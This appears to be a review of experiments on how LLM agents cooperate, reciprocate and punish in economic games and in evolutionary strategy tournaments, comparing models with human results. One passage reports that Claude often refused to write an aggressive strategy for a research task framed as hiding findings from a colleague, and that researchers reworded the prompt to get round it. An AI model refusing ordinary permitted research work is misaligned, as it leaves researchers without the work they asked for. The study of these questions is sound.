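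The team tested three older models that answer without long reasoning (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) and three reasoning models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2). The reasoning models cooperated in 91% of rounds with generous partners and 18% with extortionate ones, so their cooperation depended on how the partner played. When the partner had a good or unknown reputation, tit-for-tat best described how all three reasoning models responded to extortion.

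The partner's strategy accounted for 95% of the variation in Sonnet 4.6's cooperation that other factors left unexplained, compared with 18% for people. This statistic rises when players in the same situation behave alike, and people vary far more than models do, so the gap doesn't mean that Sonnet 4.6 reacted five times as strongly.

Agents also responded to a partner's reputation, sometimes even when the partner's behavior contradicted it. GPT-4o kept defecting against many generous partners because a questionnaire had supposedly shown them to be competitive. Sonnet 4.6 also defected against such partners at first, but soon switched to cooperation when they proved generous. Facial expressions affected the older models, which cooperated 44% of the time with competitive faces and 55% with cooperative ones. Expressions had no overall effect on the reasoning models' choices, but they did change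 those models' predictions of the partner's next move.

The models differed most in the last round. The table pools the three kinds of facial expression and covers generous partners only.

| Cooperation in the last round (%) | Good reputation | Unknown | Bad reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 57 | 53 | 47 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84 | 71 | 65 |
| GPT-4o | 98 | 98 | 19 |
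| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87 | 67 | 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5.2 defected in all 90 of these games, even when it predicted that its partner would very probably cooperate, so it was not protecting itself against being exploited. It had cooperated while there were future rounds to play, then took the extra 2 points when there were none. Sonnet 4.6 cooperated in all 90 games. People split roughly evenly between cooperating and defecting, and no model reproduced that split across all three reputations.

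Sonnet 4.6 returned defection for defection in the prisoner's dilemma, but not in a second game where doing so would only lower its score. It is therefore probably responding to the payoffs rather than just copying its partner's moves. In this second game, the "harmony game", cooperating earns a player 8 points if the partner cooperates and 7 if the partner defects, while defecting earns 7 or 3, so cooperating is best whatever the partner does. The older models cooperated only about 60% of the time, often because they matched a defecting partner even though this lowered their own score. All three reasoning models cooperated in every round, even with extortionate partners.

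It is less certain that reasoning caused the difference between the generations. The newer models also had different training, and the team asked them to explain every decision, which it did not ask of the older models in the main experiment. Even with thinking set to the minimum, the newer models cooperated almost perfectly in the harmony game.

### Paying a fair share when nothing is at stake

An agent may track one partner well but follow a fixed rule in a group. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a game designed to study climate change. Six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds, each player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reaches 120, the players keep what they have left; otherwise they lose it all with probability p.

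If each player pays an equal share of the target, 20 units, each is certain to keep the other 20. If nobody pays, each keeps 40(1 − p) on average. The group therefore gains from paying only if p is above 0.5. In an earlier experiment with the same rules, people reached the target in half of the games when the risk was 90% and in none when it was 10%.

Huynh and colleagues tested five models of the kind a firm might deploy in large numbers. When each model played copies of itself, GPT-5.6 Luna, Qwen3-235B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite all contributed about 20 units at every positive level of risk. Only Luna contributed nothing at zero risk, where a contribution helps nobody. Extreme caution could explain contributing at a risk of 10%, but not at zero risk.

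The team also had each model play with five scripted partners who all gave nothing every round or all gave 4 every round. After about six rounds of either game, further payments can no longer change the outcome. The table gives average payments before and after that point.

| Units paid | Zero risk, with copies of itself | Partners give nothing (before / after) | Partners give 4 (before / after) |
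|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 7.7 / 0.1 | 14.2 / 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 13.6 / 0.2 | 10.9 / 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 8.5 / 0.0 | 4.5 / 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 17.8 / 12.1 | 12.3 / 8.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 19.6 / 11.1 | 16.7 / 16.2 |

Haiku contributed nearly twice as much when its partners were generous, as a conditional cooperator would. Luna contributed about half as much when its partners were generous, which is closer to free-riding. Qwen and Grok kept contributing long after it could make any difference, which no belief about the other players would justify. However, the prompt did not show the running total, so some of this waste may come from poor arithmetic.

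Qwen's play also shows that a last-round defection need not come from selfish calculation. When its five partners each contributed their fair share, Qwen contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, so the group missed its target by 2 units in almost every game. At a risk of 90%, keeping those 2 units reduced Qwen's expected earnings from 20 to 2.2. It seems to have followed the round number without regard to the total in the pool. Groups of five Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents and one Qwen agent reached the target in only 11 of 30 games, while groups of six Gemini agents always reached it.

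Ignorance of the odds does not fully explain the fixed habits. In separate questions, Haiku, Gemini and Luna mostly identified which choice would earn more at a given risk, but their payments hardly changed. When the prompt said that only the player's own cash mattered, Haiku and Gemini almost stopped paying at zero risk but still paid a full share at 10%. With the same prompt, Luna paid 7.7 units at 10% and 20.1 at 90%, the largest adjustment to risk of any model.

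### A human-looking group of unlike individuals

Group totals can hide these differences in how agents decide. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) repeated a large human experiment played on networks. In each round, each player chose either to cooperate with all of their neighbours or to defect against all of them. One network was a grid of 625 players with four neighbours each, and the other was an irregular network of 604 players.

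The team compared nine open-weight models on the grid and chose Llama 4 Scout for the main analysis because its average cooperation came closest to people's. That choice partly explains why the averages are similar. As in the human groups, cooperation among the agents fell early and then levelled off, and the shape of the network made little difference.

Individual agents resembled individual people less closely. On the grid, cooperation rates had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points among people but only 7 among agents. On the irregular network, hypothetical players who each cooperated at random at the average human rate came closer to the human spread than the agents did. The agents also responded differently to their neighbours. After cooperating, their chance of cooperating again typically differed from the human figure by about 40 percentage points on the grid. After defecting,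 they responded to cooperative neighbours in the opposite way from people.

*Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025) claims that suitably calibrated models reproduce aggregate human behaviour without being told to act as particular people. Matching the aggregate may be enough to forecast average behaviour under familiar conditions, but it is a poor basis for predicting how a new rule would work, because when a rule makes a few members cooperate, its wider effect depends on how their neighbours respond.

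### When a longer memory makes cooperation worse

A player using tit-for-tat needs to remember only one round. Agents can usually see far more, and *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that helps. Two or three copies of a model played one of four games and saw between 0 and 80 past rounds. Each round had a 99% chance of being followed by another, which gives a selfish player ample reason to cooperate. But with no history, most models cooperated little, since players couldn't see or respond to what the others had done.

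Seeing a few past rounds usually made models cooperate much more, but longer histories then lowered cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. As the visible history grew from 2 rounds to 80, cooperation by Google's Gemma 3 12B in the trust game fell from 51% to under 10%. In the public goods game, cooperation by OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B fell from 75% to 4%. The prisoner's dilemma was largely an exception. Five of the seven models almost always cooperated when they could see any history, and only GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral 7B cooperated less as the history grew.

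Liu and colleagues suggest that one defection provokes another and that both then remain in the agents' visible history for many rounds. To test whether the length of the text caused the drop in cooperation, they kept 80 rounds visible in the trust game but replaced 78 of them with invented mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially, so length alone was not the cause. But any conditional cooperator would respond to a friendlier record, so the recovery does not show that the original response was irrational. Games that paired an agent seeing 2 rounds with one seeing 80 provide stronger evidence. The agent with the longer memory cooperated less, by 28 percentage points for Llama 4 Scout, although both were playing the same game.

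Written reasoning often made the problem worse. Llama 3.3 70B's cooperation fell the most in one game, from 100% of rounds when it gave only its decision to 7% when it reasoned first. Liu and colleagues then trained Mistral 7B further on examples of reasoning about long-term gains, and its cooperation in the trust game rose from 35% to 100% with 80 rounds visible. Since 98% of the training examples also ended in cooperation, the training may have taught the model to choose cooperation as much as to reason about long-term gains.

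Seeing more of a game's history can make a model more forgiving. Fontana and colleagues found that Llama 2 settled into defection within about ten rounds against an opponent who always defected. When it could see all previous rounds, it soon began to cooperate again and was cooperating fully after round 50. When it could see only ten rounds, it kept defecting, which was the best response to this opponent.

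### Which models reciprocate

Claude models give the best evidence of conditional cooperation. Sonnet 4.6 defects when a partner tries to extort it, forgives a bad reputation when the partner behaves well, and cooperates in a last round where it has nothing to gain. In Affonso's figures, Opus 4.6 also cooperated far more after a partner cooperated than after a partner defected. The evidence from Haiku 4.5 is less clear, because it adjusts to its partners but contributes its share even when there is no risk.

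GPT-5.2 looks more like a selfish player that factors in the value of a reputation. GPT-5.6 Luna is somewhat similar, but it takes little account of the odds unless it is given an explicit goal. The Gemini models differ from one another. Gemini 3 Flash often cooperated in the last round with generous partners, Gemini 3 Pro never did so in Affonso's games, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite mostly pays an equal share until the outcome is certain. Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 are the clearest examples of models that follow a fixed habit.

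How a model is labeled can depend heavily on the experiment. In Liu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, Llama 4 Scout always cooperated with copies of itself once it could see any history. It cooperated only about 30% of the time in the networks, and it barely distinguished generous from extortionate partners when de Melo and colleagues tested it.

A firm dealing with an agent like GPT-5.2 is most at risk in the final transaction, and leaving the end date open might remove that risk. With the payoffs that de Melo and colleagues used, a selfish player who would face permanent retaliation for defecting should cooperate if the chance of another round is at least (7 − 5)/(7 − 3), which is again 0.5. Their games all had a fixed end, so they do not show whether GPT-5.2 would cooperate when the end date is open.

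## Will agents pay to punish, and does it raise cooperation?

With a single partner, an agent can punish a defection by defecting in return. In a group, that response also hurts everyone who cooperated, so people in Fehr and Gächter's experiments did better when they could pay to reduce one member's earnings. Paying to punish creates a second-order dilemma, because everyone gains when free-riders expect punishment, but each member would rather leave the cost to the others.

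In the four-player game with a return of 0.4 per point, a player who withholds her 20 points gains 12. If each point spent on punishment removes 3 of hers, the others must spend 12/3 = 4 points to cancel that gain, and slightly more to make withholding a loss. If this persuades her to contribute in the next round, each of the other three receives 0.4 × 20 = 8 more points. A member who spent all 4 points on punishment therefore gains 4 overall, while one who spent nothing gains 8. The punisher gets nothing back in the last round or if the groups are about to be reshuffled.

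Punishment also reduces the group's total earnings. The 4 points spent and the 12 removed add up to 16, while each contribution she makes adds only 12, so one act of punishment has to produce at least two rounds of contributions to make up the loss. Groups gain most when the threat of punishment is so credible that members rarely have to carry it out.

### One offender and one possible punisher

Many models will pay to punish when nobody else can do it. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) ran two one-shot games in which a model could pay to punish a player who had failed to cooperate, either with the model or with someone else. Each model played each game 100 times. Gemini 2.0 Flash punished every time in both games, and DeepSeek-V3 punished 90 and 95 times. GPT-4o punished only 13 times as the victim but 98 times as an observer, so its punishment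 does not look like revenge. *Outraged AI* (2025), a study of emotion and punishment, uses the observer's version because the punisher has lost nothing.

OpenAI's reasoning model o1 punished less often than GPT-4o, doing so 4 times as the victim and 59 times as an observer. The effect of reasoning varied by model family. DeepSeek-R1 punished less often than V3 as the victim (79 times), but it punished all 100 times as an observer.

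These games don't test whether agents will punish when they could leave it to others (the second-order dilemma), because the model had no one else to rely on. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) tests this harder case in a simulated marketplace.

### Choosing a group with sanctions

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (*Corrupted by Reasoning*, 2025) also gave each group several possible punishers, and they let agents avoid punishment altogether. They adapted Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach's experiment with people. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent first joined either a group with sanctions or a group without them, then chose how much of 20 tokens to contribute. The program multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and shared the result equally among its members. Every agent had another 20 tokens, which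 it could keep or, if it had joined the group with sanctions, spend on them. Each token spent this way could raise another member's earnings by 1 or lower them by 3.

Agents saw anonymous records of the previous five rounds. The labels changed every round, so no agent could track an offender from one round to the next. The prompts described the rules but gave the agents no goal.

The team tested seven model families, all released in 2024 or January 2025, and ran o3-mini at three levels of reasoning effort. The first four models in the table are conventional and the rest are reasoning models. The human figures come from the original experiment.

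| | Contribution (out of 20) | Chose the sanctioning group | Punishments per reward | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
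| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

The conventional models contributed 69 to 94% of their tokens and the reasoning models 27 to 63%. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues distinguish four types of behaviour. The conventional models became more cooperative as the game went on, and o1-mini became less so. At low and medium effort, o3-mini contributed about the same amount throughout. In one medium-effort group, every agent gave exactly 10 tokens round after round, so there was no obvious offender to punish. The fourth type, o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini, swung between cooperation and defection, but the team could afford to run each of these models only once.

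Every model rewarded more than it punished, whereas people punished more than they rewarded. A low ratio of punishment to reward may mean only that a group had no offenders, as in Llama groups where every agent contributed all its tokens. That does not explain the low ratio for GPT-4o, whose agents almost never punished one another even though they contributed fewer than 15 tokens nearly half the time.

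The earnings show how much punishment there was. A reward only moves a token from one agent to another, while a token spent on punishment costs the agents 4 between them. Average earnings per round are therefore

40 + 0.6 × average contribution − 4 × punishment tokens spent per agent.

High-effort o3-mini agents earned 37.0 tokens but would have earned 47.5 without punishment, so each must have spent about 2.6 tokens per round on punishing. They earned less than the 40 they would have had if no one had contributed or punished. GPT-4o contributed 5 fewer tokens than Llama but earned the most, because it lost almost nothing to punishment.

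### The reasons agents gave

Agents also wrote a reason for every decision, and GPT-4o sorted the reasons into 15 categories. When deciding how much to contribute, the increasingly cooperative models cited cooperation in 92% of their decisions, compared with 28% for o1-mini. o1-mini also cited free-riding in 28% of its decisions, which the cooperative models almost never did. Cooperative reasons could also be self-interested. One Llama agent wrote that a full contribution might influence how the others rewarded and punished it.

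The models may be reluctant to punish partly out of caution. When the cooperative models decided on sanctions, 31% of the reasons they gave mentioned avoiding retaliation or punishment, even though the changing labels prevented a punished agent from singling out its punisher in a later round. These reasons are weak evidence of what caused the decisions, since a model can write a plausible reason that had no effect on its choice.

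One o1-mini agent's record is more informative because its behaviour also changed. In round 1 it joined the sanctioning group and contributed 10 tokens. The others punished it so heavily that it finished the round with about −10.7 tokens. It then moved to the group without sanctions and contributed nothing, and by round 6 it was explaining that it could free-ride there "without facing penalties". Punishment drove this agent out of the group without making it contribute more. In the human experiment, people increasingly moved to the group with sanctions.

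Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cannot show that sanctions raised contributions, because every game offered both a group with sanctions and a group without them. The strength of the threat seems to have mattered little to Llama, which probably cooperated for some other reason. It contributed 18.8 tokens on average when a punishment token removed only 1 token from its target, and 18.5 when each punishment cost 3 tokens to impose, compared with 18.7 in the main experiment. The first two figures each come from a single run.

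### When punishment lowers contributions

To test the effect of punishment, Bin Tareaf ran the four-player game with a return of 0.4 with and without it, using small open-weight models in a benchmark called SILICA. An agent could spend up to 10 points punishing each other member, and each point spent removed 3 from that member. In four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, final contributions were lower with punishment than without it, by as much as 53% of the endowment. The option to punish had sharply raised contributions among Fehr and Gächter's students.

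The agents punished readily. In the median model, they bought punishment in 97% of runs, and median spending was 2.5 points per agent per round. Spending 2.5 points removes another 7.5 from the agents being punished, for a total loss of 10 points per agent. Full cooperation earns each agent only 12 points more than no cooperation, so at that rate even a group whose members all contributed everything would keep only 2 of those 12 points per agent.

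Contributions fell most among the models that spent most on punishment, with a rank correlation of −0.84 across 11 models. Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B never punished, and their contributions did not change. Bin Tareaf concludes that these agents respond to punishment in the opposite way from people. That may be right, but some of the correlation could arise because falling contributions give agents more to punish.

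Many of the models also contributed so much without punishment that it had little room to raise their contributions. Four of the 11 ended the game without punishment contributing at least 97% of their points, and only Qwen3 32B ended below 48%. Human contributions end much lower without punishment, so it can raise them further. *Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem with a hypothetical model that always cooperates. A change that makes people cooperate more has no effect on this model, even if the model shares all their beliefs about when cooperation is worthwhile.

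### Agents that keep to one level

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, compared punishment across six sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In level-k theory, a level-0 player chooses without strategy, a level-1 player chooses the best response to level-0 players, and so on. Teo argues that a model's level depends on the type of game but stays fixed whatever happens during play.

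Most of the evidence comes from the 32-billion-parameter model. It contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end than when it had ten rounds. But telling it that the current round was the last changed its contributions at only one of Teo's five randomness settings. When Teo asked what it would contribute if the others gave a certain amount, its answer rose by about half a token or more for each extra token they gave, much as people's answers do. In actual play, its contributions did not decline over the rounds as people's do.

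Punishment did not raise cooperation at any size. The last column of the table gives the change in punishment received for each extra token an agent contributed. A positive number means agents punished higher contributors more heavily.

| Parameters | Final contribution without punishment | With punishment | Extra punishment per token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 9.78 | 9.53 | 0.07 |
| 1.5B | 12.99 | 10.79 | 0.62 |
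| 3B | 11.45 | 9.12 | −0.01 |
| 7B | 15.56 | 13.59 | 0.54 |
| 14B | 12.47 | 10.29 | 0.41 |
| 32B | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.25 |

Three of the models resemble the human groups in which Herrmann and colleagues found antisocial punishment. Free-riders in such groups may be taking revenge on the cooperators who punished them. Teo found no sign of this in the models. The correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next was between −0.13 and 0.12 at every model size. Even in the first round, when there was nothing to avenge, the 1.5B and 14B models punished high contributors more than low contributors. They may have just written larger numbers next to larger contributions. The amounts are also uncertain, because the program counted any reply it could not parse as zero punishment.

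Teo then varied the sanction's name, calling it "deduction", "fee", "points" or "punishment". No name consistently raised or lowered contributions, and the harshest, "punishment", produced the highest final contributions in three of the four models tested. Teo concludes that the cost of the sanction, not the connotations of its name, reduces cooperation.

The name given to punishment often mattered more than whether punishment was possible, so the figures support a less definite conclusion. The 14B model ended at 5.9 tokens when punishment was called "points" and 10.7 when it was called "punishment". That difference of 4.8 is more than twice the 2.2 tokens the model lost in the main comparison, which used the word "deduction". With "fee", the 7B model ended at 16.0 tokens, slightly above its result without punishment. These models clearly show nothing like the rise of about 12 tokens that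 Teo cites for people, but whether punishment lowers their results depends partly on the wording.

### Poor targeting, poor responses or small models?

Poor targeting is only part of the problem. Teo's 32B model punished low contributors, as people usually do, but its groups still gained nothing. The 3B model punished high and low contributors about equally, and its final contributions fell as far as those of the 1.5B model, which mostly punished high contributors.

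How punished agents respond probably matters more. People anticipate punishment, but an agent that contributes the same amount in every round will neither anticipate a penalty nor learn from one. Bin Tareaf inferred the response to punishment from group contributions, and Teo measured whether punished agents punished others, not whether they then contributed more. A more direct test would use a script to punish randomly chosen agents, then compare their next contributions with those of unpunished agents.

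The small size of the models may explain much of the failure. All of SILICA's models fit on one consumer graphics card, and Bin Tareaf warns that they do not show how leading models behave. Teo notes that the larger models in Affonso's study defected in the last round but Qwen 2.5 did not, so looking ahead may require a more capable model. A model could also know that punishment works on people and still fail to reproduce the effect with its agents. Zheng and colleagues tested models on 30 classic social experiments, and the best scored 0.847 at predicting the direction of an effect but only 0.453 at reproducing it through agents' interactions.

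A more capable model might respond better to punishment but still be a poor punisher. An agent like GPT-5.2, which cooperates while it can still gain from future rounds, should contribute if it expects a large enough penalty for not contributing. But it has little reason to pay to punish others once the game is nearly over. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, Bin Tareaf, and Teo all built each group from copies of a single model. A group that mixed agents that punish readily with more calculating ones would be a fairer test of the institution.

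## Does cooperation survive when agents copy successful agents?

A firm whose bargaining agent makes money will probably keep its instructions and use them elsewhere. If the agent loses money, the firm will rewrite the instructions or switch to another model. Fair dealing could therefore disappear from a market even if every agent started out fair.

In the public goods game, a lone free-rider earns more than the players who contribute. If everyone copies the highest earner, nobody contributes. Cooperation can survive this kind of copying only if cooperators benefit from one another's help often enough, for instance because they refuse to help players who don't help.

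A norm, unlike a model's disposition, belongs to a population. It consists of what the members do, what they expect of each other and how they treat violators, and it can outlast every original member. In the experiments below, written strategies, instructions or choices of model spread or die out while the models' parameters stay fixed. The experiments therefore measure what happens to a population more directly than they measure any model's disposition.

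### Judging strangers by their record

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) studies indirect reciprocity, which is helping someone because it makes other people more likely to help you later. It depends on reputation, since the person who helps you in return is not the person you helped.

The standard test is the donor game, in which a donor can give up an amount c so that a recipient gains a larger amount b. Suppose the donor's next partner knows her record with probability q and helps only people who have helped others. Giving then benefits the donor when qb > c. If b is twice c, her partner must know her record more than half the time.

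Observers can't tell a justified refusal from a selfish one if a record shows only whether each donor gave. A donor who refuses to help a known miser looks like a miser herself. Observers also need to know how the person she refused had behaved.

In Vallinder and Hughes's version, 12 agents start with 10 units each and play 12 rounds, alternating between donor and recipient. The donor can give up any amount, and the recipient receives double that. Before deciding, the donor sees what share of its resources the recipient gave away when it was last a donor. The donor also sees what share the recipient's partner in that round had given before that, and so on for up to three steps. The agents know their goal is to finish with as many units as possible, but they don't know how many rounds there will be.

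Each agent writes a one-sentence strategy before the game and follows it throughout. Afterwards, the six agents with the highest average scores over two games survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores and are prompted to adapt this advice into their own strategies. The process continues for ten generations. Every agent in a society uses the same model.

### Three societies from 2024

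Vallinder and Hughes ran five societies for each of three models. Average wealth rose over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but not reliably with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and it fell slightly in all five GPT-4o societies. In the examples they print, a first-generation Claude agent gave 40% in its opening move and a tenth-generation agent gave 62%. For GPT-4o, the opening gift fell from 20% to 6%.

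Final wealth exaggerates differences in generosity because gifts compound. If every donor gives half of what it has, agents finish with about 394 units on average. The average rises to about 931 if every donor gives 60%, and to 30,720 if every donor gives everything. A society several times as wealthy as another may therefore be only somewhat more generous.

Claude's success also depended on how its societies began. In the three that became cooperative, first-generation agents gave 50%, 53% and 54% of their resources on average. In the two that failed, they gave 44% and 47%. Vallinder and Hughes suspect there is a threshold below which a society ends up in mutual defection. Five runs are too few to establish one, but the same model under the same rules did produce quite different norms.

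When donors saw only one step of the record, cooperation grew less in the Claude societies, and the modest growth in the Gemini societies disappeared. Changing the multiplier from 2 to 1.5 or 3 made no qualitative difference.

### Selection, or a habit of rewriting?

There is little evidence for the obvious explanation of Claude's rise, that generous agents earned more and passed on their strategies. In Claude's best run, selection favoured more generous agents in six generations, about as many as expected by chance. In GPT-4o's best run, it did so in two.

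New agents may instead have changed the survivors' strategies in a consistent direction. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Over ten generations, a small bias like this could raise or lower giving even if the program chose survivors at random. The rise in giving would then reflect a disposition of the model after all, which appears when it edits another agent's strategy.

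Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge they cannot rule this out. A control group in which survival does not depend on earnings would help. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) includes one, but in a different experiment. The agents in that experiment are also not told the rules of their market, so they cannot plan around them.

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) objects that the donor game has a fixed number of rounds, so selfish players who reason backward from the last round would never give. The agents did not know which round was last, which weakens this objection.

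### A punishment that Claude hardly used

In a second set of runs, donors could also spend x units to remove 2x from the recipient. Average wealth rose in the Claude societies, fell sharply in the Gemini societies and changed little in the GPT-4o societies.

Gemini agents punished in 14.29% of encounters, GPT-4o agents in 1.65% and Claude agents in 0.06%. Five runs contain at most 7,200 encounters, so Gemini agents punished at most about a thousand times and Claude agents about four times. Punishment explains Gemini's losses because each act destroys three units for every one spent, and those units can no longer be given away and doubled. The single-generation groups that Bin Tareaf studied also lost much of their earnings this way.

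Four punishments can have directly affected only a few Claude agents. The threat of punishment may have been enough to improve cooperation, since the prompt warned agents that others might punish them too. But Claude societies varied so much from run to run that the second five societies may just have had more generous first generations. Claude's improvement is therefore weak evidence that its agents can use punishment well.

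All three models are now old, and there seems to be no published rerun of the whole experiment on newer ones. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) tested one part of it, how models judge donors in the donor game. Most model families were moving away from judging donors only by whether they gave, and towards a norm that excuses refusing to help someone with a bad reputation. That should make cooperation easier to sustain. However, the judgements also varied with the story's setting and with the gender and cultural background suggested by people's names, and a model that judges refusals sensibly may still not give when it is the donor.

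### Tournaments between written strategies

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) had models write complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which then ran as ordinary computer programs. For each of three kinds of prompt, they asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies each. The first kind of prompt described the game directly, the second had the model criticise and revise its first attempt, and the third disguised the game as a situation such as a trade negotiation.

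In a population of 12 agents, every pair played a match of 1,000 rounds, and for each match an agent used a strategy drawn at random from those written under its instruction. After all pairs had played, the program picked one agent with probability proportional to its total score and copied its instruction to another agent chosen at random. This continued until all 12 agents had the same instruction. If the instructions made no difference to scores, each one's chance of taking over would equal its starting share of the population, so the aggressive instruction would take over a third of the time when the three instructions started with equal shares.

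With the direct prompt and an equal start, aggressive strategies won only 14% of the time for ChatGPT-4o and 4% for Claude. Cooperative and neutral strategies behaved almost identically, both roughly playing tit-for-tat, so a win for either is an equally cooperative outcome. The tournament's best evidence of a cooperative disposition is that the neutral strategies were so cooperative. Claude also often refused to write an aggressive strategy for a story about hiding findings from a scientific colleague, which is another sign of this disposition. The team responded by changing the story to one about commercial engineering, and the refusals are not reflected in the results.

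The payoffs explain why the starting mix matters. Two of ChatGPT-4o's cooperative strategies earned 3.00 points each per round against each other, and two aggressive ones earned 1.81. When a cooperative strategy met an aggressive one, the aggressive strategy earned 2.09 and the cooperative one 1.55. Aggressive strategies therefore do better only when most opponents are aggressive. In a population of eight aggressive agents and four others, all of them earn about 1.94 points per round, so selection initially favours neither type. Aggression won 66% of the time from that start, close to its two-thirds share of the starting population. With Claude's strategies, the same mix gave aggressive agents about 1.51 points and the others about 1.86, and aggression won only 36% of the time.

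### The same tournament with newer models

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the tournament in May 2026 with four newer models and 500 simulated populations per condition instead of 100. In the noisy version, each move had a 10% chance of being reversed. The table shows results for the direct prompt. Its first column shows how often aggressive strategies cooperated with cooperative ones. In every model, cooperative strategies cooperated with each other in nearly every round.

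| | Cooperation by aggressive strategies | Aggression wins: equal start | Equal start, noise | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 26% | 14% | 16% | 66% | 59% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15% | 4% | 15% | 36% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30% | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
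| GPT-5.4 Mini | 3% | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |

The main result held up. Without noise, aggressive strategies won less often than their starting share for all four models and all three kinds of prompt, partly because they were often bad at the game. GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies defected almost constantly, provoked constant retaliation and earned about 1.08 points per round against cooperative opponents. Gemini 3.1 Pro's were more restrained, earned 2.40 and won more often. A low figure in the table can therefore result from poor aggressive strategies as well as from robust cooperative ones.

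Noise helped aggressive strategies in every case where the strategies started in equal proportions. Willis and colleagues suggest that noise hides exploitation, because an opponent cannot tell a deliberate defection from an accident. Noise also disrupts cooperation among cooperative agents, who need high earnings from each other to outcompete aggressive ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperative strategies earned 2.99 points against each other without noise and 2.07 with it.

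Asking a model to revise its strategies usually made the aggressive ones more profitable. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, revision raised the success rate of aggressive strategies that started in the majority from 12% to 59%. But revised aggressive strategies earned 2.43 points each per round when playing each other, up from 1.00 before revision. These "aggressive" populations were therefore fairly cooperative, so the winning instruction is a poor predictor of how the population ends up behaving.

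Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that the developer predicts results better than the model's generation does, and highlights Gemini 2.5 Flash, for which aggression won up to 77% of the time. That figure comes from simulations with noise in which two-thirds of the population began aggressive. With the direct prompt, equal starting shares and no noise, only Gemini 3.1 Pro differed significantly from the others, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The study tested only one model each from Anthropic and OpenAI, and each developer's model also turned its own strategies into code, so the comparison cannot isolate the developer's influence. The 500 simulations reuse one set of 75 strategies per model and prompt, which makes the results precise for those strategies, but a second set from the same model might behave differently.

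### From pairs to crowds

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) moves from pairs to anonymous groups, where players see only how many others cooperated and cannot single out a defector. The paper first appeared in February, and a later revision tests Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini.

The models again wrote strategies that ran as programs, this time under either a "collective" instruction (such as "prosocial" or "altruistic") or a "selfish" one. Across all possible histories of a short four-player public goods game, the collective strategies cooperated 68% of the time for Claude, 67% for GPT and 39% for Gemini. The selfish strategies cooperated 8%, 9% and 14% of the time, respectively.

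The simulation then followed 512 users, initially spread evenly over the models and instructions. In each generation, a user looks at one other user and copies that user's model and instruction with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β × payoff gap)),

where the gap is the other user's payoff minus their own. With β at 1, its value in the main runs, a user copies someone who did better by one unit 73% of the time. Users also switch model or instruction at random now and then, so no option disappears for good. This should make the starting mix matter less than in the 12-agent tournaments.

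The next table shows where the population settled after 2,000 generations. Welfare ranges from the worst possible group result to the best. In the threshold game, everyone receives a benefit if at least half the group contributes.

| | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Threshold | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
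| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

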